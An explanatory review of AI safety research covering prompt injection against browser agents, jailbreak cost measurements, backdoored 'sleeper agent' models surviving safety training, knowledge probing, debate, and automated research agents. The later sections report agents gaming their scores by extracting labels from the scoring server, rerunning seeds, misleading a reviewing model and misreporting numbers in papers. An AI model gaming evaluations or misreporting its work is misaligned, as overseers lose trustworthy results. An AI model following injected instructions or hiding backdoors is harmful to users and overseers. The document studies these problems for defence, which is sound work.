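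ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. The model proposes one, a simulator runs the browser agent against it, and the model receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again. In one test, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that work and adjusts the safeguards around it.

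Similar training gave image models modest robustness but did not protect the Go programs from new opponents. OpenAI reported no success rates from before and after its update, so the benefit is hard to judge.

David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, was blunter the same month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token from all the text it has received. David C therefore sees "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the same way".

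His article links to the paper by Nasr and colleagues, so this is one of the clearer cases of a negative result influencing official advice.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

If an agent will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, the remaining option is to limit the harm this can cause. David C recommends treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. The designer should assume that an attacker can use every tool the agent has. Ordinary software outside the model should then restrict those tools, because it won't follow instructions in injected text.

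One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Suppose an assistant can read email, search private files and send messages. When it opens an email from a stranger, the surrounding program stops it from searching the files or sending messages. The email may still fool the model, but the model can no longer leak anything. This works however clever the injection is, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Two 2025 papers, one by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich and one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, develop designs of this kind.

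The rule makes the agent less useful, because many people want an assistant that can read an invoice from a stranger and pay it. A developer can allow such tasks by having the agent ask the user to approve each payment, as Atlas does for purchases and emails, but the protection then depends on users reading the requests. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to give it narrow instructions.

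The Decoder, a technology news site, objects that comparing injections to scams shifts responsibility from the company to its users. It considers agents hard to justify for banking or confidential documents until the flaw is fixed. David C similarly advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Measuring what an attack costs

Once developers accept that attackers can succeed, they need to measure a safeguard by how hard it is to break, much as makers of safes and locks can say how long their products hold against someone with tools. Anthropic argued for its classifiers in this way, writing that the few jailbreaks that get through take far more effort to find. As of February 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to release a model with dangerous capabilities if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and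 the company hoped the classifiers would do so for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, of two models released six months apart, the later one took 40 times as long to break for biological misuse. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and it shares them with the companies so they can fix the flaws. In 2026 its testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

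The large improvement applies only where companies have worked for it. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. He attributed the gains to effort and investment, and said that more capable models are not safer by default.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, instead measures the cost of finding a jailbreak in dollars. It tested each of four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 that experts helped design, using only published techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini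 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could say only that the cost was above $14,200.

These figures depend on who is attacking. Of the 448 jailbreaks FAR.AI found for Grok, 385 came from the 500 expert-designed attacks and 63 from the 1,000 random ones. FAR.AI calls the test a floor, and a model that withstands published techniques may still fail against someone who invents a new one. The same caution applies to Anthropic's bounty, where outside experts succeeded after paid testers had failed.

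### Do layers solve the problem or postpone it?

If a developer layers two safeguards that each stop 95% of attempts and fail independently, one attempt in 20 gets past each safeguard alone, but only one in 400 gets past both. If attackers can tell which safeguard stopped them, however, they can beat each one separately and then combine the two tricks, which takes about 40 attempts, 20 for each safeguard.

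Layers of defence multiply an attacker's work only if they fail on different attacks and reveal little about why an attempt failed. Nasr and colleagues found that adding more detectors did not fix the underlying weakness, but most of the detectors they tested were built in the same way, and their attack could see the detector's confidence score. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's errors overlapped less with a classifier's than two classifiers' errors did with each other, which suggests that mixing methods helps. A company can also hide its detectors' scores from users.

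Attackers who get past the layers may also get less useful help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions while it followed two kinds of disguise that attackers had used against the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and 32.3% with the other. A novice relying on such answers would often be misled without knowing it. But the gap between the two disguises suggests that attackers could find one that reduces accuracy less, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge.

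Those who think layers only delay attackers can point to how short the delay is at present. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence which a cluster of processors can overcome in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographer's sense, and AISI's experts typically need less than a day. Only one person has to find a jailbreak, because others can copy it until the company repairs the weakness. If one model refuses, an attacker can turn to a weaker one. *State of Jailbreaks* notes that layers do almost nothing for models with public weights.

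Which side is right depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. Layered defences are a reasonable solution to misuse of a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers. The company can watch for repeated attempts, close accounts and retrain the model, and each extra hour of work will discourage some attackers. For an agent that can empty a bank account, making successful attacks rarer is not enough, and strict limits on its actions offer better protection than another classifier. Against a well-funded group seeking help with a weapon, layers probably only delay success, and the value of the delay depends on whether defences improve faster than the attackers' tools. The published measurements cannot settle that, because AISI and FAR.AI record the effort needed to find a jailbreak but not how long it keeps working afterwards, which also affects the harm.

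## Which other failed techniques redirected alignment research?

A model can misbehave on inputs that nobody thinks to test. Developers rely on safety training to make good behaviour generalise to those inputs. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sleeper Agents* by giving models a known fault and then trying to train it out.

### Safety training against planted backdoors

A backdoor is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code until a request contains a certain phrase, and then add security flaws. Hubinger and colleagues trained deceptive strategies of this kind into large language models and then applied the standard remedies, an experiment reviewed in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). They tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's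 answers and training favours the well-rated ones, as well as fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training.

The backdoors persisted, and adversarial training made the problem worse by teaching the models to hide the outward signs of deception while keeping the backdoor.

A backdoor can survive because training mostly corrects behaviour that it sees. If a trigger appears in one in a million ordinary prompts, a set of 100,000 training prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Without the trigger, the model behaves perfectly and there is nothing to correct. Adversarial training should do better because it searches for failures, but if it finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, the model can learn to distinguish the real trigger from the imitations and so pass more tests while keeping the backdoor.

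*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats the result as a lower bound on how hard deception is to remove. The argument is that the researchers knew about the backdoors and trained against them, so deception that emerges unplanned should be even harder to remove. This would follow only if planted and unplanned faults were otherwise alike. A planted backdoor may be unusually hard to remove because its makers tied it to a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. A model with a general habit of deceiving would show it on many prompts, giving training more chances to correct it. But a planted fault may also be unusually shallow, as Deeb and Roger suspected of facts that fine-tuning adds.

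*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) has since described a natural case in a version of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. After safety training with direct preference optimisation, the model refused harmful requests when they came alone but complied far more often when the researchers added a harmless formatting instruction. Before that stage of training, it had almost never complied in either case. Nobody had planted the behaviour, which came from flaws in automatically generated training data. Standard safety tests miss it because they present harmful requests without such additions.

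This case shows that conditional misbehaviour can arise by accident, which supports the worry behind *Sleeper Agents*. It doesn't show that such behaviour resists removal, because here safety training created the behaviour rather than failing to remove it.

The clearest change since 2024 is in how researchers test methods for inspecting models. They now often plant a fault in a model and check whether a method can find it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) call these deliberately faulty models, or model organisms, a key tool for evaluating interpretability methods. It is harder to tell how much of this change was due to *Sleeper Agents*, since researchers had several reasons to want models with known faults.

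The main dispute in 2026 is about how realistic model organisms are. Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that developers usually check only whether the planted behaviour appears, and should also check that the model has kept its general abilities and that its activations and written reasoning still look natural. In their comparison, preference training left models closer to the original than ordinary fine-tuning did. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how researchers train a quirk into a model strongly affects how easily they can interpret it. Changing only the source of the training data made the same quirk easier or harder to interpret. These experiments used harmless quirks in two models of about a billion weights, so they provide little evidence about deception in large models. But they suggest that a detection method can succeed or fail because of how someone built the test.

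### Finding what a model believes without labels

If training can't guarantee honest answers, researchers could try to read a model's knowledge directly from its activations. Linear probes can do this with labelled examples, but nobody can label questions that no human can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses logical consistency in place of labels.

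It starts from yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals. The researcher writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and records the model's activations for both versions. Since the two versions obviously differ in their last word, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No". A probe then gives each version a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss small:

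L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

The first term measures consistency. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could satisfy the first by answering 0.5 every time. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25.

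The formula contains no correct answers. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this logical structure and that few other features inside a model would share it. They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions. When they excluded one model that had been trained on most of those sets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% when the models answered in the usual way. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

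*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also tested CCS with misleading prompts, which placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. These prompts lowered the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find what a model knew even when its answers were wrong. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence came largely from one model.

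Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an odd number of words. Let the probe give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the number is odd, and the reverse when it is even:

- Odd number of words: [1 − (1 − 0)]² + [min(1, 0)]² = 0
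- Even number of words: [0 − (1 − 1)]² + [min(0, 1)]² = 0

This probe has a perfect loss of 0 but has learned nothing about cats. A probe that always recognised the truth would also have a loss of 0, so minimising the loss doesn't favour it. A second proof shows that any CCS probe can be turned into a probe for any other yes-or-no property without changing its loss, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected.

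The proofs show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A linear probe may be unable to count words from a model's activations. What the probe learns depends on which features stand out most, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see whether it would learn the wrong one.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" (2023) tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains probes on a language model's internal activations to find what the model knows without using labelled data. CCS had classified film reviews well as positive or negative. When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, its accuracy on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering,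 two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data, failed in the same way.

"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" first tested probes on prompts with an irrelevant word such as "Banana" added at the end. Real datasets don't end that way, so a more plausible test inserted the opinion of a character named Alice into prompts containing film reviews. The probes predicted what Alice thought of the film and ignored the review. In a subtler version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes trained with Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) differed only in their random starting values, but nearly half of them gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on everything else. The two standard methods were mostly unaffected in this version.

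Farquhar and colleagues also found that the consistency condition seemed to contribute little to CCS's performance. CCS agreed with principal component analysis, which ignores consistency, far more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. They credit Scott Emmons with noticing earlier that principal component analysis was about 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' results.

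A defender of CCS can object that the distractions were artificial. In an instruction-tuned model, the probes picked up Alice's opinion as clearly only when the prompt repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that their probes may have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than Alice's beliefs. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained on internet text needs to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and that each of these would pass a consistency test. This seems right, and it is the most important part of their argument because it also applies to methods that add further logical conditions.

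*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) cites the problem of prominent distractions and tries to fix it by changing how the method normalises activations. That may remove the effect of a stray word, but better normalisation can't separate a model's own beliefs from those it attributes to somebody else. The probes that developers have since put into products, such as Google's for Gemini, are trained on labelled examples. This works for harmful requests, which people can recognise, but not for questions beyond human knowledge, which were the reason for avoiding labels.

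The method's use of activations from contrasting pairs of texts has lasted. Farquhar and colleagues thought these activations might still be useful, and in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used such pairs to find directions in the model's activations.

### Debate as an aid to human judges

Debate approaches the same problem from outside the model. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who knows less than the debaters can still tell who is right.

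Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified form of debate with people in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Fourteen professional writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right or a wrong answer to questions about them, supporting each argument with up to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could see the whole story, some also saw the quotations, and others saw the quotations and the arguments.

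The table gives the share of correct answers, broken down by why the researchers picked the wrong answer. They picked it because it had fooled earlier readers in a hurry, because readers of the full story thought it was the best decoy, or for both reasons.

| Wrong answer had | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
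| Seemed the best decoy to full readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Done both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but the arguments didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

Parrish and colleagues warned that the result might be specific to their setup and was not strong evidence against debate in general. They suspected that debate needs rebuttals, but they found no benefit in a follow-up with counter-arguments either. Readers who remember only the two titles could easily conclude that debate doesn't help people.

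Two members of the follow-up's team then joined a larger experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which recruited mostly experienced competitive debaters and used the same kind of story question. This time, judges could not read the story and saw only the passages the debaters quoted. They could ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they wanted, though longer debates slightly lowered their scores. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate, compared with 74% with what the researchers call consultancy, in which a single expert argued for one answer that was wrong half the time.

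Michael and colleagues list the differences from the earlier studies as possible reasons for the gain. Later evidence casts doubt on one of them, debate length. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Hiding the text probably matters more. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), AI models served as both debaters and judges, and debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone on tasks with no hidden text.

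The two studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to good quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether debate between two opposing experts works better than consultancy, in which a single expert may be lying. Both results can be correct. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, so consultancy was easy to beat. When GPT-4 took the experts' roles, debate lost its advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at arguing for wrong answers, so a lone GPT-4 consultant misled judges less.

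### When debate helps

By 2026 researchers had begun to identify the conditions under which debate works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model solved the problem, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model that could see everything judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the judges' scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and did not raise them in the other two.

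In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers that the judge would otherwise have accepted. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The successful pairings also used the more capable models.

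Studies with human judges are more encouraging, though the gains are modest. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, and both groups judged factual claims more accurately after debate than after consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose little-known scientific and technical subjects and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after it, and did not improve with consultancy.

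That is a real gain, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall may be due to chance.

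Debate was originally a proposal for training models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested that use in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the correct answers reached a peak of 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

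Debate training worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge tended to believe, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads critics to fool the judge by default. They also describe a separate experiment by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to win with spurious objections. Debate is therefore much more promising than its early results suggested, but it has a known weakness.

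### How far each failure reaches

In all three cases, the usual test could not rule out a second explanation for a good result. A model may behave well after safety training because the trigger is missing. A probe may answer correctly because truth is the most prominent feature in that dataset, and a judge may do well because the quotations contain the answer. Researchers exposed these problems with small changes to the tests. They included the trigger, added a stray word, or removed the arguments and kept the quotations.

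The findings differ in what could overturn them. Farquhar and colleagues' proof holds for every model, however capable, but covers only one training objective. They also predict, but did not prove, that other methods will mistake somebody else's beliefs for the model's own. *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard training can fail to remove a known backdoor, but a better training method could succeed. Parrish and colleagues' null result was the easiest to supersede, because it applied to one combination of readers, stories and time limits, which later researchers changed.

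The consequences of overinterpreting each result also differ. If developers wrongly assume that accidental faults are as hard to remove as planted ones, they spend extra effort looking for triggers. If researchers had taken the 2022 experiments as proof that debate doesn't work, they would have abandoned a method that later helped human judges and reduced reward hacking in training.

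## What do research agents judged by a score do with ideas that fail?

Research on debate continued after its first null results because Parrish and colleagues published them in enough detail for others to change the conditions and try again. AI agents could produce many more such results than people do, since they run hundreds of experiments and their logs record every failure. But a failed experiment helps other researchers only if the agent tested the idea fairly and reported what happened.

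### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 at Anthropic worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from those labels with the aim of outperforming the small one. The small model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion, and the main task was to tell which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

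PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that gets 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The comparison probably favors the agents, because the researchers did not look for new methods. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data.

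To test whether the ideas worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two of them to tasks in which a model judges whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline on code. Another strong method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

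The researchers themselves then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the model by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. They suspect that they measured the model's preferences too crudely, by asking only for a one-letter choice. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how the 0.97 method would have done. It is still the study's most informative negative result, and the agents had no reason to look for it, because their score covered only the two small models.

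One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, used CCS, the unsupervised probing technique that Farquhar and colleagues had shown can settle on any prominent feature. The agent used the teacher's labels to decide which way the probe pointed and gave little weight to examples where probe and teacher disagreed, which may be a sensible fix. The agents usually also ran ablations, which are repeat experiments with one component removed, and dropped the parts that added nothing. Each dropped part was a small negative result, but the published descriptions cover only the parts that remained.

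### Dead ends and shortcuts

During development, Wen and colleagues compared two ways of treating an idea that scores badly. An evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best-scoring ideas, uses only the score, so it may abandon a whole direction because one run went wrong. An agent can read the training log, find a technical fault, correct the settings and run the experiment again. They prefer the agent's approach but did not confirm the comparison at full scale.

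The researchers also see the logs as a benefit to science, since scientists usually publish only what worked. Later agents could search the logs or train on them. But a logged failure still needs interpretation. Reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in this study, and the researchers think the models may have been too small for them. Someone searching the logs would find the failures but might not find that explanation.

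The agents also raised the score in ways that had nothing to do with supervision. Besides the shortcut in mathematics, an agent ran the code to see which pieces worked. Another trick was to group the code by which model had written it, because some groups contained more correct answers. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the PGR rose or fell.

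In the simplest trick, an agent trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the best result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be about 1.9 points above the method's true score, so a useless change can look like progress.

The researchers caught these hacks but had predicted none of them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

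### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger study with more safeguards. Copies of Claude Opus 4.8 trained small open models to misbehave less. The study covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

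The agents had three to five public benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 90%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average would be 53%, but the geometric mean would be (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 38%. A method that closed nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent could not win by excelling on a single test. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

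Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method and the reasons for trying it. The system froze this text before any results came in, so the agent could not revise its reasoning afterwards. A monitoring model compared the text with the code and rejected methods whose code did not match. Every failed method therefore had a written rationale that others could check.

The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for models that themselves reward hack. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to draw out bad behaviour. These checks are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents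 optimise against a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over.

The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour the researchers worked on. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. It is also hard for an untested idea to score above zero, because the geometric mean is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. For three of the seven kinds, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

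Anthropic's summary of the study includes a more flattering comparison, between the agents' best methods and people's average ones. On deception, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. The summary also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

The agents explored less than the number of attempts suggests. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. They also made the least progress on that problem. Some 220 attempts by five agents are fair evidence that this technique has limits on a small model, at least with 30 minutes of training. But the leaderboard ranked methods by score, and no agent was tasked with writing that conclusion down.

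A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, and one called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewing model. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The true rate may be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

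In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate how close its best attempt came to the released model.

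### Agents that had to write a paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied agents that had no score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to a team of agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. One question was how to control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new tabular data differ from a model's training data. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

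Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they went wrong when those hypotheses failed. They tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours and wrote up what was left as a negative finding.

On the question about tables, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within the first fourteen hours. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this step "a huge leap". The agent's automated reviewer also objected that six failed statistics don't rule out a seventh. The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats, and finished with 59% of its budget for model use unspent.

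A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose a new method truly raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. If the old and new methods are each tested on a separate set of 100 examples, a standard significance test will detect the improvement only about 12% of the time. With 2,000 examples each, that rises to about 94%. An agent that tries several good ideas at the smaller size will probably reject most of them.

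Still, the agents were more honest than the researchers had expected. Seven of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick results. The logs showed no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. When one late replication seemed to reverse a negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

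Some of the collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking, because the agents had to deliver a paper, could not abstain, and could always write a negative paper once an idea had failed. Kirgis and colleagues define reward hacking more narrowly, requiring an agent to pass off an unsupported claim as a success. The disagreement matters to anyone who plans to count negative results as useful output, because an agent could produce them with little effort by testing ideas badly.

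The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that agents had written the papers. Repeating the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software produced similar failures, so the choice of model or software is a less likely explanation.

In 2025, the system AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which reported a method that had not worked, scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it as agreed beforehand. An AI-written paper about a failed idea can therefore satisfy reviewers, but this doesn't show that its finding is sound, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, conference reviewers often lack the time or expertise to determine whether a result is correct.

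### What agents conclude from their own experiments

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 119 existing agent runs on three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks recorded the true result of each experiment, so the researchers could compare it with what the agent concluded. These were the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to train a small language model faster, and Chip-Bench, where they improve hardware designs. An experiment counted as a true improvement if it beat the run's best result so far.

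| The agent concluded | Truly an improvement, speedrun | Truly an improvement, Chip-Bench | Built on later, speedrun | Built on later, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Nothing stated | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, agents were almost always right when they concluded that an idea had failed, but wrong about five times in six when they concluded that one had worked. Repeating an identical run changed the result by more than most real changes did, so agents often mistook luck for success. They then built on nearly all of the supposed successes, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments extended an improvement that was not real.

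On Chip-Bench, the agents' conclusions gave almost no information about whether a design was better. A fifth of the designs they judged no better were improvements. Agents also built on designs they considered failures about as often as on those they considered successes, so the speedrun pattern is not universal.

On the third benchmark, PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to fine-tune a small model, and they reached a lasting conclusion on only 37% of 6,115 experiments. Shi and colleagues also measured how agents responded when evidence contradicted one of their ideas. An agent got credit if it later repaired the idea or stated a cause for the failure, but not if it merely noted that the idea had not worked. GPT-5.6 averaged 43% and GLM-5.2 averaged 67%. After a bad result, agents moved to a different subject in their next experiment 40% to 52% of the time, depending on the model.

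These figures depend on a language model's reading of the logs, though a second reading changed the scores only slightly. They also depend on agents writing down their reasoning, and both Claude models in the study recorded too little for most of their runs to get a score on contradicted ideas. The finding that agents leave about half of their contradicted ideas unexplained therefore applies mainly to the other models.

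### What reaches the written report

When agents write papers, they can leave out unflattering results that are in their files. *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of fifteen open scientific problems, collected 135 papers from nine agents, and an automated judge passed only 21 for integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Checks for open cheating, such as typing a desired value into the code, almost never found any.

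This looks more like carelessness than fabrication, but a number from the wrong run can hide a null result just as a made-up one can. The pass rate of 21 in 135 is uncertain, because on a sample of 30 papers a second judge passed twice as many as the first.

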